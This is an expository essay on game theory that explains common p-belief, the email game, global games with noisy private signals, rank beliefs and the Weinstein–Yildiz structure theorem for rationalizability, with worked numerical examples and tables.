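It matters that each statement is about both players at once. Morris points out that after a roll of 3 in the die example, every chain of the form "Ann believes that Bob believes that Ann believes E" holds with probability at least 0.6 at each link, yet E is not common 0.6-belief. Bob thinks it 2/3 likely that Ann 0.6-believes E, and 2/3 likely that she 0.6-believes that he 0.6-believes E, but only 1/3 likely that both are true. This problem does not arise with common certainty, because someone who is certain of two things is certain of both together. For lower probabilities, the gap between the chains and common belief can be very large. Morris constructs an event for which all the chains almost always hold at 0.999, but which is never common 0.501-belief. His construction uses about 5 × 10¹³²¹³ states, and he proves that no such gap is possible with fewer than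 nine.

Monderer and Samet's original list does not repeat E at each step. The list above, which Chen and colleagues use, does repeat it and fits rationalizability better. In the investment game, where success pays 1 and failure costs 2, a player needs to be at least 2/3 sure of success to invest. If each player mishears the announcement with probability 0.2, then after hearing "good" Ann is 80% sure that the state is good and 68% sure that Bob heard "good", but only 64% sure of both. The good state is common 2/3-belief by the original definition but not by the stricter one, and investing is not rationalizable. The choice of definition hardly matters when p is close to 1, because common p-belief in the original sense implies common (2p − 1)-belief in the stricter sense.

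### Why common p-belief preserves behaviour

Monderer and Samet's theorem compares a game whose payoffs are common certainty with one in which, before anyone learns anything, the payoffs are only very likely to be common p-belief, with p close to 1. For any equilibrium of the first game, the second has an approximate equilibrium in which the players almost always act as they did in the original equilibrium and no player can gain more than a little by switching.

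Oyama (2015), in *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs*, a set of lecture slides named after the paper, gives a short proof for strict equilibria, in which each player would lose by switching. First, require every type with common p-belief of the payoffs to play its part in the original equilibrium, and let all other types choose freely. This restricted game has an equilibrium. Then check whether the restricted types would want to break the rule. Each of them assigns a probability of at least p to the payoffs being the expected ones and the other player also following the rule. Let D be the most that a player could ever gain by switching actions, and let η be the loss from switching when everything is as expected. Switching then gains at most

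(1 − p)D − pη.

This is zero or negative once p reaches D/(D + η), so the restriction was unnecessary and the players are in an exact equilibrium of the new game. If the original equilibrium is not strict, η may be zero and a player may gain up to (1 − p)D by switching, so the general theorem guarantees only an approximate equilibrium.

Rationalizability has a corresponding result that applies to a single type, after the player has received her information, and it needs no common prior. Let t be the type for which a payoff state θ is common certainty, and let t¹, t², … be a sequence of other types. Chen and colleagues show that two conditions are equivalent:

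- For every p below 1, tⁿ has common p-belief of θ for all large n.
- In every game, every action that is strictly rationalizable for t is rationalizable for tⁿ for all large n.

The first condition implies the second by much the same argument as before. If a is strictly rationalizable for t with margin η, some conjecture about the other player's surviving actions justifies it. A type with common p-belief of θ can hold the same conjecture for the case where the state is θ and the other player also has common p-belief of θ. She assigns this case probability at least p. Once p reaches D/(D + η), a is still a best reply whatever she believes about the remaining cases. The same reasoning applies to the other player, so a survives every round of elimination.

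The smaller the margin in a game, the closer p must be to 1. If players will accept a small loss, however, one value of p is enough for all games whose payoffs lie within a given range, because the loss from playing an action that is rationalizable for t is then at most (1 − p)D.

A slight variant of a game in Oyama's slides shows why common p-belief is also necessary. Each player can stay out and get 0, or invest. Investing pays 1 − p if the state is θ and the other player invests too, and −p otherwise. A player who thinks success has probability x expects

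x(1 − p) − (1 − x)p = x − p

from investing, so she is willing to invest exactly when x is at least p. In round one of the elimination, investing survives for types that p-believe θ. In round two, it survives for types that p-believe both that the state is θ and that the other player's type passed round one. The rounds therefore reproduce the list in the definition, and investing is rationalizable exactly for the types with common p-belief of θ.

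Suppose that for some p below 1, types arbitrarily far along the sequence lack common p-belief of θ. In the game built with that p, investing is not rationalizable for those types, although it is strictly rationalizable for t by a margin of 1 − p. So no weaker condition on beliefs can preserve predictions in every game.

The investment game is this game with p = 2/3 and payoffs three times as large. The email game with Morris and Shin's payoffs is the same game with p = L/(L + M), where L is the loss from taking the risky action alone and M is the gain from success. If L = 4 and M = 2, then p = 2/3, so the risky action is rationalizable exactly for types with common 2/3-belief of the risky state, the state in which that action can succeed.

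### A misheard announcement and an endless exchange

In the announcement example with error rate ε, a player who heard "good" assigns a probability of (1 − ε)² to the state being good and the other player having heard "good" too. Let F be the event that both heard "good". Whenever F occurs, both players assign (1 − ε)² to F and the good state together, so the good state is common p-belief with

p = (1 − ε)².

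For ε = 0.05 this is 0.9025. It cannot be higher, because a player who heard "bad" assigns the good state a probability of only 0.05 and so does not satisfy the first statement. As ε falls to zero, p rises to 1, which is why rare mishearing is harmless in every game.

In the email game, let q be the chance of losing a message, since p now stands for a degree of belief, and let the two states be equally likely. By Bayes' rule, Bob₀, who has received nothing, then assigns the risky state a probability of

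(q/2) / (1/2 + q/2) = q / (1 + q).

The accepted manuscript of Chen and colleagues' 2017 paper appears to swap Bob₀'s two probabilities, assigning 1/(1 + q) to the risky state. This matters because 1/(1 + q) approaches 1 as q falls, whereas a player who hears nothing over a reliable network should conclude that probably no message was sent.

Ann₁ knows that the state is the risky one, but she assigns a probability of 1/(2 − q) to her message having been lost. That leaves

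1 − 1 / (2 − q) = (1 − q) / (2 − q)

for Bob having received it. Every later type assigns the same probability to its own last message having arrived.

Now suppose that q is below 1/2 and p is above (1 − q)/(2 − q). Ann₀ knows that the state is safe, so she does not p-believe that it is risky. Bob₀ does not p-believe it either, because his probability for the risky state is q/(1 + q), which is less than (1 − q)/(2 − q) when q is below 1/2. Ann₁ can therefore have common p-belief of the risky state only if she p-believes that she faces Bob₁, but her probability for that is (1 − q)/(2 − q), which is less than p. Bob₁ can then have it only if he p-believes that he faces Ann₂, and his probability for that is also (1 − q)/(2 − q). The same argument rules out each later type in turn, so no type has common p-belief of the risky state.

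When p is exactly (1 − q)/(2 − q), every type from Ann₁ and Bob₁ onwards has common p-belief. To see this, let F be the event that both computers have sent at least one message. Further messages thus add levels of knowledge without raising p. The table below compares Ann's position in several settings, each with an error or loss rate of 5%.

| Ann's position | Orders of belief that match common certainty | Highest p for common p-belief |
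|---|---|---|
| She heard "good" | 0 | 0.9025 |
| She sent the only permitted message | 1 | 0.95 |
| Endless exchange, her screen shows 1 | 1 | 0.487 |
| Endless exchange, her screen shows 50 | 99 | 0.487 |

With L = 4 and M = 2, coordination requires common 2/3-belief, which the players have in the first two settings but not in the endless exchange. A more reliable network would not change this, because (1 − q)/(2 − q) stays below 1/2, while L/(L + M) is above 1/2 whenever L exceeds M. If L is 1 instead of 4, the players need only common 1/3-belief, which even Ann₁ has.

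### When more information reduces common belief

Information can therefore make people more certain of the facts but less able to act on them together. Morris isolates this effect in an example without messages. In it, a random whole number is 0 with probability δ, 1 with probability δ(1 − δ), 2 with probability δ(1 − δ)², and so on. If δ = 0.05 and neither player learns anything about the number, both think it 95% likely that the number is not 0, and both know that the other thinks so, so the event that the number is not 0 is common 0.95-belief.

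Now let Ann learn which of the sets {0}, {1, 2}, {3, 4}, … contains the number, and let Bob learn which of {0, 1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5}, … contains it. Usually both are now certain that the number is not 0. But the lower number in each pair is slightly more likely. If Bob learns {0, 1}, he thinks the number is probably 0. If Ann learns {1, 2}, she thinks it is probably 1, and so that Bob probably thinks it is 0. The same reasoning continues through the higher pairs, as in the email game. The event is therefore no longer common p-belief for any p of 1/2 or more, and two players who needed common 2/3-belief to coordinate would have done better to learn nothing.

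Extra information does not undermine Aumann's result about common knowledge in this way. Aumann proved that people with a common prior cannot have common knowledge that they assign different probabilities to the same event. Monderer and Samet showed that if the two probabilities are only common p-belief, they can differ by at most 2(1 − p), and Zvika Neeman later halved this bound. Morris shows that the 2(1 − p) bound holds even when the players would have to ignore some of their information for the probabilities to be common p-belief. This result depends on the common prior, but the link between common p-belief and rationalizable actions does not.

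## Global games and small private noise

Private information can also destroy common belief in a more ordinary setting than an endless exchange of emails, when people separately observe an economic fact, each with a small error. Carlsson and van Damme (1993) studied this case in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*. In a *global game*, as they called it, the payoffs come from a random draw among many possible games, and each player observes the draw with some noise. They showed that, for two players with two actions each, iterated elimination leaves a single prediction as the noise vanishes, even where the game without noise has two equilibria.

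### An investment game with noisy signals

*Global Games*, a survey by Morris and Shin (2000), works through an example from the 1993 paper. Ann and Bob each decide whether to invest. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Bob invests | Bob does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| Ann invests | θ, θ | θ − 1, 0 |
| Ann does not invest | 0, θ − 1 | 0, 0 |

The payoff state θ can be any real number. Suppose first that its value is common certainty. If θ is above 1, investing is better whatever the other player does, and if θ is below 0, staying out is better. When θ is between 0 and 1, there are two equilibria without randomisation. For example, when θ is 0.4, a player who invests gains 0.4 if the other invests and loses 0.6 if the other stays out. Expecting the other to invest and expecting the other to stay out are both self-fulfilling, so both actions are rationalizable.

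Now suppose that each player sees only a private signal x, equal to θ plus an error. The errors are independent and normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Assume for the moment that no value of θ is more likely than any other beforehand. After seeing x, Ann's belief about θ is normal with mean x and standard deviation σ. Her belief about Bob's signal has the same mean but a standard deviation of √2σ, because it reflects his error as well as hers. Since investing pays θ if Bob invests and 1 less if he does not, she expects

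x − Pr(Bob does not invest).

The elimination starts from two *dominance regions*, the ranges of signals for which one action is best whatever the other player does. A player never invests after a signal below 0 and always invests after a signal above 1.

Let σ be 0.1, and suppose that Ann's signal is 0.1. She thinks it 24% likely that Bob's signal is below 0, in which case he will not invest. Her expected payoff from investing is therefore at most 0.1 − 0.24 = −0.14, and the second round removes investing for her. In general, once a round has removed investing for all signals below k, a player with signal x can expect at most

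x − Φ((k − x) / (√2σ))

from investing, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This bound rises with x, so the next round removes investing for every signal below the point where it is zero. The game is symmetric, so the same calculation works downwards from 1 for not investing.

| Round | Investing removed for signals below | Not investing removed for signals above |
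|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.148 | 0.852 |
| 3 | 0.245 | 0.755 |
| 4 | 0.314 | 0.686 |
| 5 | 0.363 | 0.637 |
| 6 | 0.399 | 0.601 |
| 20 | 0.499 | 0.501 |

The boundaries stop moving only where k = Φ(0) = 1/2. So not investing is the only rationalizable action for a player with a signal below 1/2, and investing is the only one for a player with a signal above 1/2.

Less noise makes each step smaller but doesn't change their limit. With σ = 0.01, the second round reaches only 0.027, but the cutoff is still 1/2. If θ is 0.4, both players almost certainly stay out, even though each is practically sure that θ is close to 0.4 and that both would gain by investing together. With no noise, both actions are rationalizable again.

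As σ falls, a player's beliefs at each order approach those of someone for whom θ = 0.4 is common certainty, so her type converges in the product topology. But the event that θ is positive never becomes common p-belief for any p above 1/2. Suppose some event F passed the fixed-point test for such a p. There would have to be a lowest signal a player could have when F occurs, because otherwise some players would have signals so low that they doubted θ was positive. A player with that lowest signal thinks it only 50% likely that the other player's signal is at least as high as hers, so she gives F a probability of at most 1/2, which is too low to pass the test. The email game uses an earlier, discrete version of this argument.

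Uniqueness depends on the dominance regions, even if θ rarely falls in them. If everyone were certain that θ lay between 0.1 and 0.9, there would be an equilibrium in which both players always invest and another in which neither ever does, however noisy the signals.

### Why the outcome is risk dominant

The cutoff of 1/2 matches a criterion that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten had proposed for choosing between equilibria. In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, an action is *risk dominant* if it is the best reply to the belief that the other player is equally likely to take either action. Under that belief, investing here has an expected payoff of θ − 1/2, so it is risk dominant when θ is above 1/2.

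When the two players have different payoffs, let p₁ be the lowest probability of Bob's investing at which Ann is willing to invest, and let p₂ be the corresponding number for Bob. Investing is then risk dominant if p₁ + p₂ < 1, a form of the definition given in Oyama's lecture slides *Global Games* (2024). The noisy game leads to the same condition. Suppose Ann starts investing at signal k₁ and Bob at signal k₂. At her cutoff Ann is indifferent, so she must assign probability p₁ to Bob's signal being above k₂. If no value of θ is favoured beforehand, this is the probability that Bob's error exceeds Ann's by more than k₂ − k₁. At his cutoff, Bob must assign probability p₂ to Ann's signal being above k₁, which is the probability that his error exceeds hers by less than k₂ − k₁. These two probabilities add up to 1. When the noise is small, the cutoffs are close together, so players switch actions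 almost exactly where p₁ + p₂ = 1, whatever the shape of the noise distribution.

Risk dominance has little to do with efficiency. Ann and Bob would both gain by investing together whenever θ is positive, yet they stay out whenever it is clearly below 1/2. Morris and Shin report work by Baliga and Morris on whether talking would help. Suppose each player also receives a small amount δ whenever the other invests. This does not change anyone's best reply, so the prediction without communication is unchanged. If δ is zero or negative, there is an equilibrium in which the players truthfully announce their signals and invest whenever doing so is efficient. If δ is positive, each would like to persuade the other to invest even when planning to stay out, and this equilibrium disappears.

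The assumption that all values of θ are equally likely is only a convenience. When the noise is small, any smooth prior is nearly flat over the range a player still considers possible. Morris and Shin prove that for any margin around the cutoff, however narrow, each signal outside the margin has only one rationalizable action if the noise is small enough.

### Beliefs about rank

The result also holds for a large population. Let investing pay θ − 1 + l, where l is the proportion of the others who invest. The cutoff is again 1/2. To see why, consider a player with signal x who wonders what proportion of the others have higher signals. If the state is θ, this proportion is 1 − Φ((x − θ)/σ). It is below some number z exactly when θ is below x − σΦ⁻¹(1 − z), and given x, the probability of that is

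Φ(−Φ⁻¹(1 − z)) = z.

She therefore considers every proportion between 0 and 1 equally likely. Whatever the size of the noise, she learns about θ from her signal but not about her own rank in the population. Uniqueness survives as σ goes to zero because a player at the cutoff remains just as unsure whether others are more or less optimistic than she is, however small σ becomes.

The players do not need to work through the elimination. A player could estimate θ from her signal, treat all values of l as equally likely and choose the best action. Away from the cutoff, her belief about l would be wrong, but her action would be the equilibrium one. The survey calls this action *Laplacian*, after Laplace's advice to assign equal probabilities when there is no reason to favour any possibility. More generally, if π(l, θ) is the gain from investing and it increases in both l and θ, the cutoff θ* solves

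∫₀¹ π(l, θ*) dl = 0.

Goldstein and Pauzner use a version of this formula to study bank runs. A bank that promises more to people who withdraw early insures them better against a sudden need for cash, but it also changes the threshold below which everyone runs. According to the survey's text, a more generous promise lowers the threshold, but the survey's equation implies that it raises the threshold and makes runs more likely. A model with two equilibria and no way of choosing between them cannot capture this trade-off between insurance and the risk of runs.

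Morris, Shin and Yildiz (2016), in *Common belief foundations of global games*, work directly with players' belief hierarchies instead of noisy signals. A player's *rank belief* is the probability she assigns to her payoff parameter being higher than her opponent's. Morris, Shin and Yildiz show that players have a unique rationalizable action whenever there is approximate common certainty of rank beliefs, and they argue that this condition produces the results in the noisy models.

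In the investment game, a player who expects θ to be x is willing to stay out only if she assigns a probability of at least x to the other player's staying out. Take the most optimistic type for whom staying out is rationalizable, and let x̂ be her expectation. If she thinks it 50% likely that the other player is less optimistic, she can assign at most 1/2 to his staying out, because staying out is not rationalizable for anyone more optimistic than she is. So x̂ is at most 1/2. By a symmetric argument, the least optimistic type for whom investing is rationalizable expects at least 1/2. Investing is therefore the only rationalizable action for types who expect more than 1/2, and staying out is the only one for types who expect less. This argument does not require players to observe θ with noise.

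The 2016 result covers finitely many players. *Interim correlated rationalizability in large games* extends the argument to a continuum of players, for which economists had lacked a suitable model of belief hierarchies. A player's rank is now the proportion of people she expects to be no more optimistic than she is. If every player whose expectation of θ is above some threshold has a rank lower than her expectation, the paper's general lemma implies that investing is the only rationalizable action for all of those players. When ranks are close to 1/2 throughout the middle range of expectations, the lowest such threshold is close to 1/2.

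The paper also derives a proposition closer to the 2016 result. The proposition requires approximate common belief, to within ε, that everyone's rank is within ε of 1/2. This condition seems too demanding for the example the paper applies it to, where θ lies between −1 and 2. The most optimistic player who met the condition would expect at least a proportion 1 − ε of the others to be no more optimistic, but her rank could be at most 1/2 + ε. Both can be true only if ε is at least 1/4, and the proposition then covers only players who already have a dominant action. The general lemma avoids this problem because it allows ranks to differ from 1/2 inside the dominance regions.

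Uniqueness can hold even when ranks are not near 1/2. In *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2007) study a game in which investment succeeds if enough people invest. They show that the outcome is unique if a higher signal never makes a player think they rank higher. They compare such a player to a student who gets a high mark and concludes that the test was easy and that most of the class did even better. If ranks are the same for every signal but not uniform, the outcome is still unique but may not be the Laplacian one.

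### When public information restores several equilibria

Public information can make rank beliefs vary sharply with private signals. If a reliable public forecast puts θ at 0.5 and Ann's own signal is 0.7, she will suspect that her signal is too high and that Bob's is lower.

Morris and Shin make this precise in the linear game. Let θ now be normal with a publicly known mean y and standard deviation τ, while the private errors have standard deviation σ as before. A player whose overall expectation of θ is κ thinks that another player is less optimistic with probability Φ(√γ(κ − y)), where

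γ = (σ² / τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²) / (σ² + 2τ²).

If everyone invests above a common cutoff, a player at the cutoff must be indifferent, so the cutoff has to satisfy κ = Φ(√γ(κ − y)). The right-hand side is steepest at κ = y, where its slope is √(γ/2π). If this slope is at most 1, the equation has one solution. The condition for a unique outcome whatever the value of y is therefore

γ ≤ 2π.

When it fails, there are several equilibria for some values of y. The table gives the largest private noise that the condition allows.

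| Standard deviation of θ given public information (τ) | Largest private noise (σ) that guarantees uniqueness |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.034 |

Halving τ from 0.2 to 0.1 cuts the permitted private noise to about a quarter. So when public information is good, private signals must be far more accurate than it is to guarantee a unique equilibrium. If σ and τ are both 0.1 and y is 1/2, there are equilibria with cutoffs very close to 0, at 1/2 and very close to 1, so nearly all the indeterminacy of the game without noise returns.

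Public information matters even when the outcome is unique. With τ = 0.2 and σ = 0.1, the condition for uniqueness holds, and a player at a cutoff of 1/2 would need her private signal to fall by about 0.039 to offset a rise of 0.01 in the public mean. If the public mean mattered only as evidence about θ, a fall of 0.0025 would be enough. The survey suggests that this may be why financial markets seem to overreact to central bank announcements that contain little news, since each trader also learns what the other traders have heard.

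Morris and Shin (2007) report a further difficulty, raised by Atkeson, by Angeletos and Werning, and by others. Markets produce public information through prices, which reveal more when traders have better private information, so τ falls along with σ. If prices are always exactly as accurate as private signals, for example, then γ is 2/(3σ²), and the condition for uniqueness holds only if σ is at least 0.33. Accurate private information then leads to several equilibria instead of removing them. Policy can have the same effect, since a government that defends its currency at great cost may reveal how strong it thinks the economy is.

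The result can also fail when players learn about one another's behaviour in other ways. In *Observing Actions in Bayesian Games*, Kuhle and Grafenhofer (2019) give players noisy private observations of one another's actions, and find several equilibria when these observations are precise but only one when they are imprecise. In *The Signaling Role of Leaders in Global Games* (2022), followers see whether a leader has invested. Near the signal at which the leader switches between investing and not investing, a follower's rank belief can jump from 0 to 1/2, and uniqueness can fail.

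Public information does not always have this effect. In *A Global Game with Heterogenous Priors*, Kuhle (2013) shows that the equilibrium is unique when players openly disagree enough about θ beforehand, and that sufficiently precise public signals can also ensure uniqueness. In the linear game, a precise announcement that θ is about 1.5 makes investing dominant for almost everyone, which leaves little room for a second equilibrium.

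### More players, more actions and the shape of the noise

In *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, Frankel, Morris and Pauzner (2003) extend the 1993 result to any number of players and actions, provided each player's incentive to choose a higher action grows when others choose higher ones. As the noise vanishes, only one strategy profile survives the elimination, but which one may depend on the distribution of the noise.

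With two players and two actions, only the probability that the other player's signal is above or below a single cutoff matters, and the calculation for risk dominance shows why the shape of the noise does not affect the outcome. With three actions, each player has two cutoffs, which may be no further apart than the typical error in a signal. A player whose signal is at one cutoff must then consider how likely the other player's signal is to fall between that player's two cutoffs, which depends on the shape of the noise. Groups with unequal payoffs raise a similar problem, because each member may have a different cutoff. The 2003 paper also gives conditions on payoffs under which the outcome does not depend on the noise, as in symmetric games with two actions like the large investment game above.

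With more complicated noise, the outcome may not be unique even in the limit. *Low-Rank Payoffs and Limit Uniqueness in Global Games* (2026) reports a result by Veiel for games with two players, many actions and noise in several dimensions. In a class of these games with complementarities, the outcome is unique in the limit exactly when the payoffs rule out a certain kind of cycle in which each change of action is an improvement. The paper shows that such cycles cannot arise if payoffs depend on a single underlying factor, such as a demand shock that scales the return to every action.

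Complementarities are also a restrictive assumption. In the bank-run model, once the bank has run out of money, each further withdrawal leaves less for others in the queue, so the gain from joining the run shrinks. Goldstein and Pauzner still prove that there is a single equilibrium when the noise is uniformly distributed. Morris and Shin write in their survey that they do not know whether the proof that no other equilibria exist extends to other kinds of noise.

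### A prediction or a product of the noise

Economists who apply global games usually treat the unique equilibrium as a prediction. Anand and König (2026), in *Multiple equilibria?*, a review of models of financial crises, argue that it gives policymakers precise and testable conclusions that the model with several equilibria cannot. The 2000 survey justifies the practice by attributing the multiple equilibria to two convenient assumptions, that everyone has common knowledge of the fundamentals and that everyone is certain how others will behave in equilibrium.

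Critics reply that the noise is just as artificial, and Morris and Shin set out their objections in a 2007 paper. If nobody can say what the noisy signals are in a real market, there is no basis for arguing about whether they are more precise than public information. Players in a global game also have common knowledge of how the signals work, which is hardly more realistic than common knowledge of the payoffs. And private noise is only one of many ways to depart slightly from common knowledge.

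Rank beliefs answer the objection about signals fairly well. Nobody has to identify the noise if players are unsure whether they are more or less optimistic than others, and economists could ask people about this directly. In his 2019 presidential address, *Coordination and Incomplete Information*, Morris calls the story of signals drawn from a commonly known distribution a "stale metaphor" and recommends testing assumptions about rank beliefs themselves, in the laboratory or elsewhere. He also no longer claims to have a general method for choosing between equilibria. The theory makes a prediction where common knowledge of uniform rank beliefs is a reasonable assumption, and strong public signals make it less reasonable. He adds that in his work with Yildiz, the noisy-signal story produces uniform rank beliefs only after large shocks.

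This seems the right way to limit the claim, but it requires applied economists to show more than they usually do. They would have to show that people in a particular bank run or currency crisis really are uncertain about their rank, when those people may have learned a good deal about it from prices and news reports. Where economists cannot show this, they may still be able to draw some conclusions. Angeletos and Pavan (2013), in *Selection-free predictions in global games with endogenous information and multiple equilibria*, identify predictions that hold in every equilibrium of such a game but cannot be derived from the version with common knowledge.

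It is harder to answer the objection that the noise is only one of many possible small changes to beliefs. Penta (2013) notes in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty* that global games assume strategic complementarity is common knowledge and need dominance regions only for the highest and lowest actions. If the modeller also drops those restrictions, as Weinstein and Yildiz do, other small changes to beliefs can select any action that was originally rationalizable.

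## The structure theorem for rationalizable actions

Weinstein and Yildiz (2007) proved in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* that if enough payoff states are possible, then for every rationalizable action, some small change in beliefs makes it the only rationalizable one.

Let t be a finite type and let a be any of its rationalizable actions in a game G. If G satisfies a condition called *richness*, there is a sequence of finite types t¹, t², … such that

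tⁿ → t in the product topology, and R(tⁿ, G) = {a} for every n.

Each tⁿ belongs to a finite model in which every type has exactly one rationalizable action. By upper hemicontinuity, a is also the only rationalizable action for all types close enough to tⁿ. The theorem extends to whole models. If a strategy assigns a rationalizable action to every type in a finite model, then in some nearby model the assigned action is each type's only rationalizable action.

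### What richness requires

Richness means that for every action a of every player, there is a possible payoff state θᵃ in which a is strictly dominant. The original model can give these states probability zero, as long as somebody could believe in them.

In the investment game from the last section, investing pays θ if the other player invests and θ − 1 otherwise, so richness holds if θ can be above 1 and can also be below 0. In an auction with a hundred possible bids, richness requires a state for each bid, including bids that no sensible bidder would make. In a game with simultaneous moves, richness holds automatically if the modeller places no restrictions on payoffs. But if only one payoff state is possible, each player has only one possible belief hierarchy, so there are no beliefs to perturb and a game with two equilibria keeps both.

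### Building the nearby types

The proof begins by breaking ties. Suppose Ann's type t has a conjecture under which a is a best reply, perhaps tied with another action. A new type holds this conjecture with probability 1 − δ and assigns the remaining δ to the state θᵃ. Since a is a best reply under the original conjecture and strictly better than any alternative at θᵃ, it is the new type's only best reply. Weinstein and Yildiz make this change for every type and every rationalizable action at once, which keeps the model finite. As δ goes to zero, the new hierarchies converge to the old ones.

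The next stage makes a the only rationalizable action, by building types up from the dominance states:

1. If a type has common certainty of θᵃ, round one of the elimination leaves her with a alone.
2. Now suppose a is Ann's unique best reply to some belief p about the payoff state and Bob's action. Replace each action b of Bob's with a type of Bob for whom b is dominant, as built in step 1. Ann's new type assigns the probability p(θ, b) to the pair of θ and that type. Her first-order belief has not changed. But each type of Bob she considers possible has only one action left after round one, so in round two she can hold only the conjecture p, and only a survives.
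3. Repeat the construction, using the types from the previous step in place of Bob's dominance types.

After k repetitions, the new type agrees with the original at the first k orders of belief, and a is the only action left after round k + 1. Higher orders of belief therefore still determine the outcome, however many lower orders the modeller fixes.

In the investment game, both actions are rationalizable when the players have common certainty that θ is 0.4. Let U₀ be a type with common certainty that θ is 1.2. U₀ gets at least 0.2 from investing, so U₀ invests. Let U₁ be certain that θ is 0.4 and that the other player is of type U₀. U₁ expects 0.4 from investing, so U₁ invests too. U₂ is certain that θ is 0.4 and that the other player is of type U₁, and so on. Investing is the only rationalizable action for each of these types.

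A second chain starts from D₀, a type with common certainty that θ is −0.4, who stays out. D₁ is certain that θ is 0.4 and that the other player is of type D₀, so she expects a payoff of −0.6 from investing and also stays out. Every later type in the chain stays out too. U₅₀ and D₅₀ have the same beliefs at the first fifty orders, matching those of a type with common certainty that θ is 0.4, but U₅₀ must invest and D₅₀ must stay out.

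These types do not share a common prior, since U₁ is certain that θ is 0.4 and certain that the other player is certain that it is 1.2. But the result does not depend on the lack of a common prior. Weinstein and Yildiz adapt the email game to build a pair of models with common priors. In the model that selects investing, θ is 1.2 or 0.4 with equal probability. Ann learns which, and if it is 0.4 the computers exchange messages, each of which gets lost with probability 1/2. Ann₀ knows that θ is 1.2 and invests. Bob₀ thinks it 2/3 likely that he faces Ann₀, Ann₁ thinks it 2/3 likely that she faces Bob₀, and each later type assigns the same probability to the type before it. When θ is 0.4, a player needs to be 60% sure that the other will invest, so investing spreads along the whole chain. In the other model, −0.4 replaces 1.2, and staying out spreads instead.

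The high loss rate matters here because a type from Ann₁ onwards assigns probability 1/(2 − ε) to the type before it, where ε is the loss rate, and this exceeds 60% only if ε is above one third. Staying out needs only 40%, which this probability always exceeds, so it spreads at any loss rate. In this game, a network with a loss rate of one third or less can therefore select only the risk-dominant action, while one with a higher loss rate can select either.

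More ordinary information can also select either action. Suppose that private signals have standard deviation σ and that public information puts θ around y with variance σ/√(2π). As σ falls, both kinds of information become exact, and the private signals become much the more accurate of the two. The outcome is unique, with a cutoff κ that approaches the solution of

κ = Φ(√π(κ − y)).

If y is 1, the cutoff is about 0.05, and a player whose signal is 0.4 invests. If y is 0, the cutoff is about 0.95, and she stays out. In both cases her beliefs at each order converge to common certainty of 0.4.

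Weinstein and Yildiz's general theorem with a common prior relies on a 2003 result by Barton Lipman. He showed that if every combination of state and types has positive probability, a common prior places no restriction on any finite number of orders of belief. It still rules out some infinite hierarchies, but each of these agrees with an allowed hierarchy up to any chosen finite order.

### Is multiplicity a knife-edge?

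For any game that satisfies richness, the theorem implies that the types with a single rationalizable action form an *open and dense* set in the universal type space. The set is dense because every type has such types arbitrarily close to it. It is open because types close enough to any of them have the same single action. Economists therefore say that uniqueness is *generic*. Harsanyi and Selten had looked for extra principles of rationality that would pick one equilibrium in every game. Here, common certainty of rationality is enough to determine a single action for every type in an open and dense set.

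An open and dense set of types need not contain most types in the sense of probability. For example, if we put a small interval around every fraction between 0 and 1, with lengths that add up to 0.01, the intervals together form an open and dense set but cover at most 1% of the range. Weinstein and Yildiz also warn that their result does not show that types with several rationalizable actions are few under other notions of size.

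The theorem also shows that a finite type has several rationalizable actions exactly when it lies on the boundary between open sets of types that each have a different single action. The paper calls this a "knife-edge" case. For example, common certainty of θ = 0.4 lies on the boundary of both the set where players must invest and the set where they must stay out. On this view, a model with common certainty of payoffs has many solutions because it simplifies many different situations that each have one solution.

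Whether multiplicity is fragile in practice depends on how beliefs might differ from the model. In the misheard announcement, both actions are rationalizable for a player who heard "good" over a range of error rates, so someone who is unsure only of the error rate will find multiplicity throughout that range. If there is also a possible state in which investing is dominant, the player's type at each of these error rates has neighbours with only one rationalizable action, but no error rate produces those neighbours' beliefs.

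### Why refinements do not help

When a game has several equilibria, economists often use a *refinement*, a rule that keeps some equilibria and discards others, such as choosing the equilibrium that is best for everyone. Weinstein and Yildiz consider a researcher who can learn any finite number of orders of the players' beliefs, with some small error. She calls a prediction robust if it holds in every model consistent with what she has learned when she applies the same refinement to each. They prove that a prediction is robust if and only if it is true of all rationalizable strategies, so the refinement yields no additional robust predictions. They had reached a similar conclusion, for generic payoffs, in an earlier working paper, *Finite-Order Implications of Any Equilibrium*.

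If a refinement discards a rationalizable action, that action is the only rationalizable one for some nearby type, so the refinement must select it there. In the investment game with θ = 0.4, choosing the equilibrium that is best for everyone predicts investment, but not investing is the only rationalizable action for nearby types like D₅₀. Risk dominance predicts no investment, but investing is the only rationalizable action for nearby types like U₅₀. The result holds even if the researcher considers only finite models with a common prior.

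It does depend on the researcher having no idea which nearby models are likely, as an example in the paper shows. Suppose she gives probability 1/3 to common certainty of 0.4 and 1/3 to each of the two message models. In either message model, Ann's first ten orders of belief match common certainty only if Ann has sent at least six messages, which has probability 1/2048. If the researcher finds that they match, then by Bayes' rule she should be about 99.9% sure that there is common certainty of 0.4, and she can use whichever refinement she prefers for that case.

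Weinstein and Yildiz reply that this kind of prior makes sense only if there was an actual earlier stage at which nobody had private information, and that in many situations the earlier stage is only a modelling device. This is a good answer for a one-off negotiation, but it is less convincing when an economist has studied many similar auctions or bank runs and has some idea of which beliefs are common.

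Agreement order by order may also not be the right standard of closeness. U₅₀ and D₅₀ are close to common certainty of 0.4 in the product topology, but neither has common p-belief of it for any positive p. A definition of closeness based on behaviour would place them far from it and from each other. Weinstein and Yildiz defend the product topology as a description of what an outside observer can check, since nobody can examine infinitely many orders of belief. That seems right, but it makes the theorem a result about the limits of the modeller's knowledge, not about how far real players' beliefs are likely to stray from the model. The theorem also assumes that players reason without limit, and robust refinements become possible if players may doubt that others do so.

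### Fewer payoff states

The chains of types must begin with a player for whom a particular action is dominant, and in many applications such a player would be very strange. Penta points out that an auction model satisfies richness only if it drops common knowledge of basic facts, for example that bidders know the rules or prefer to pay less. He compares the dominance types to the "crazy" types in models of reputation, who play a fixed strategy regardless of their interests.

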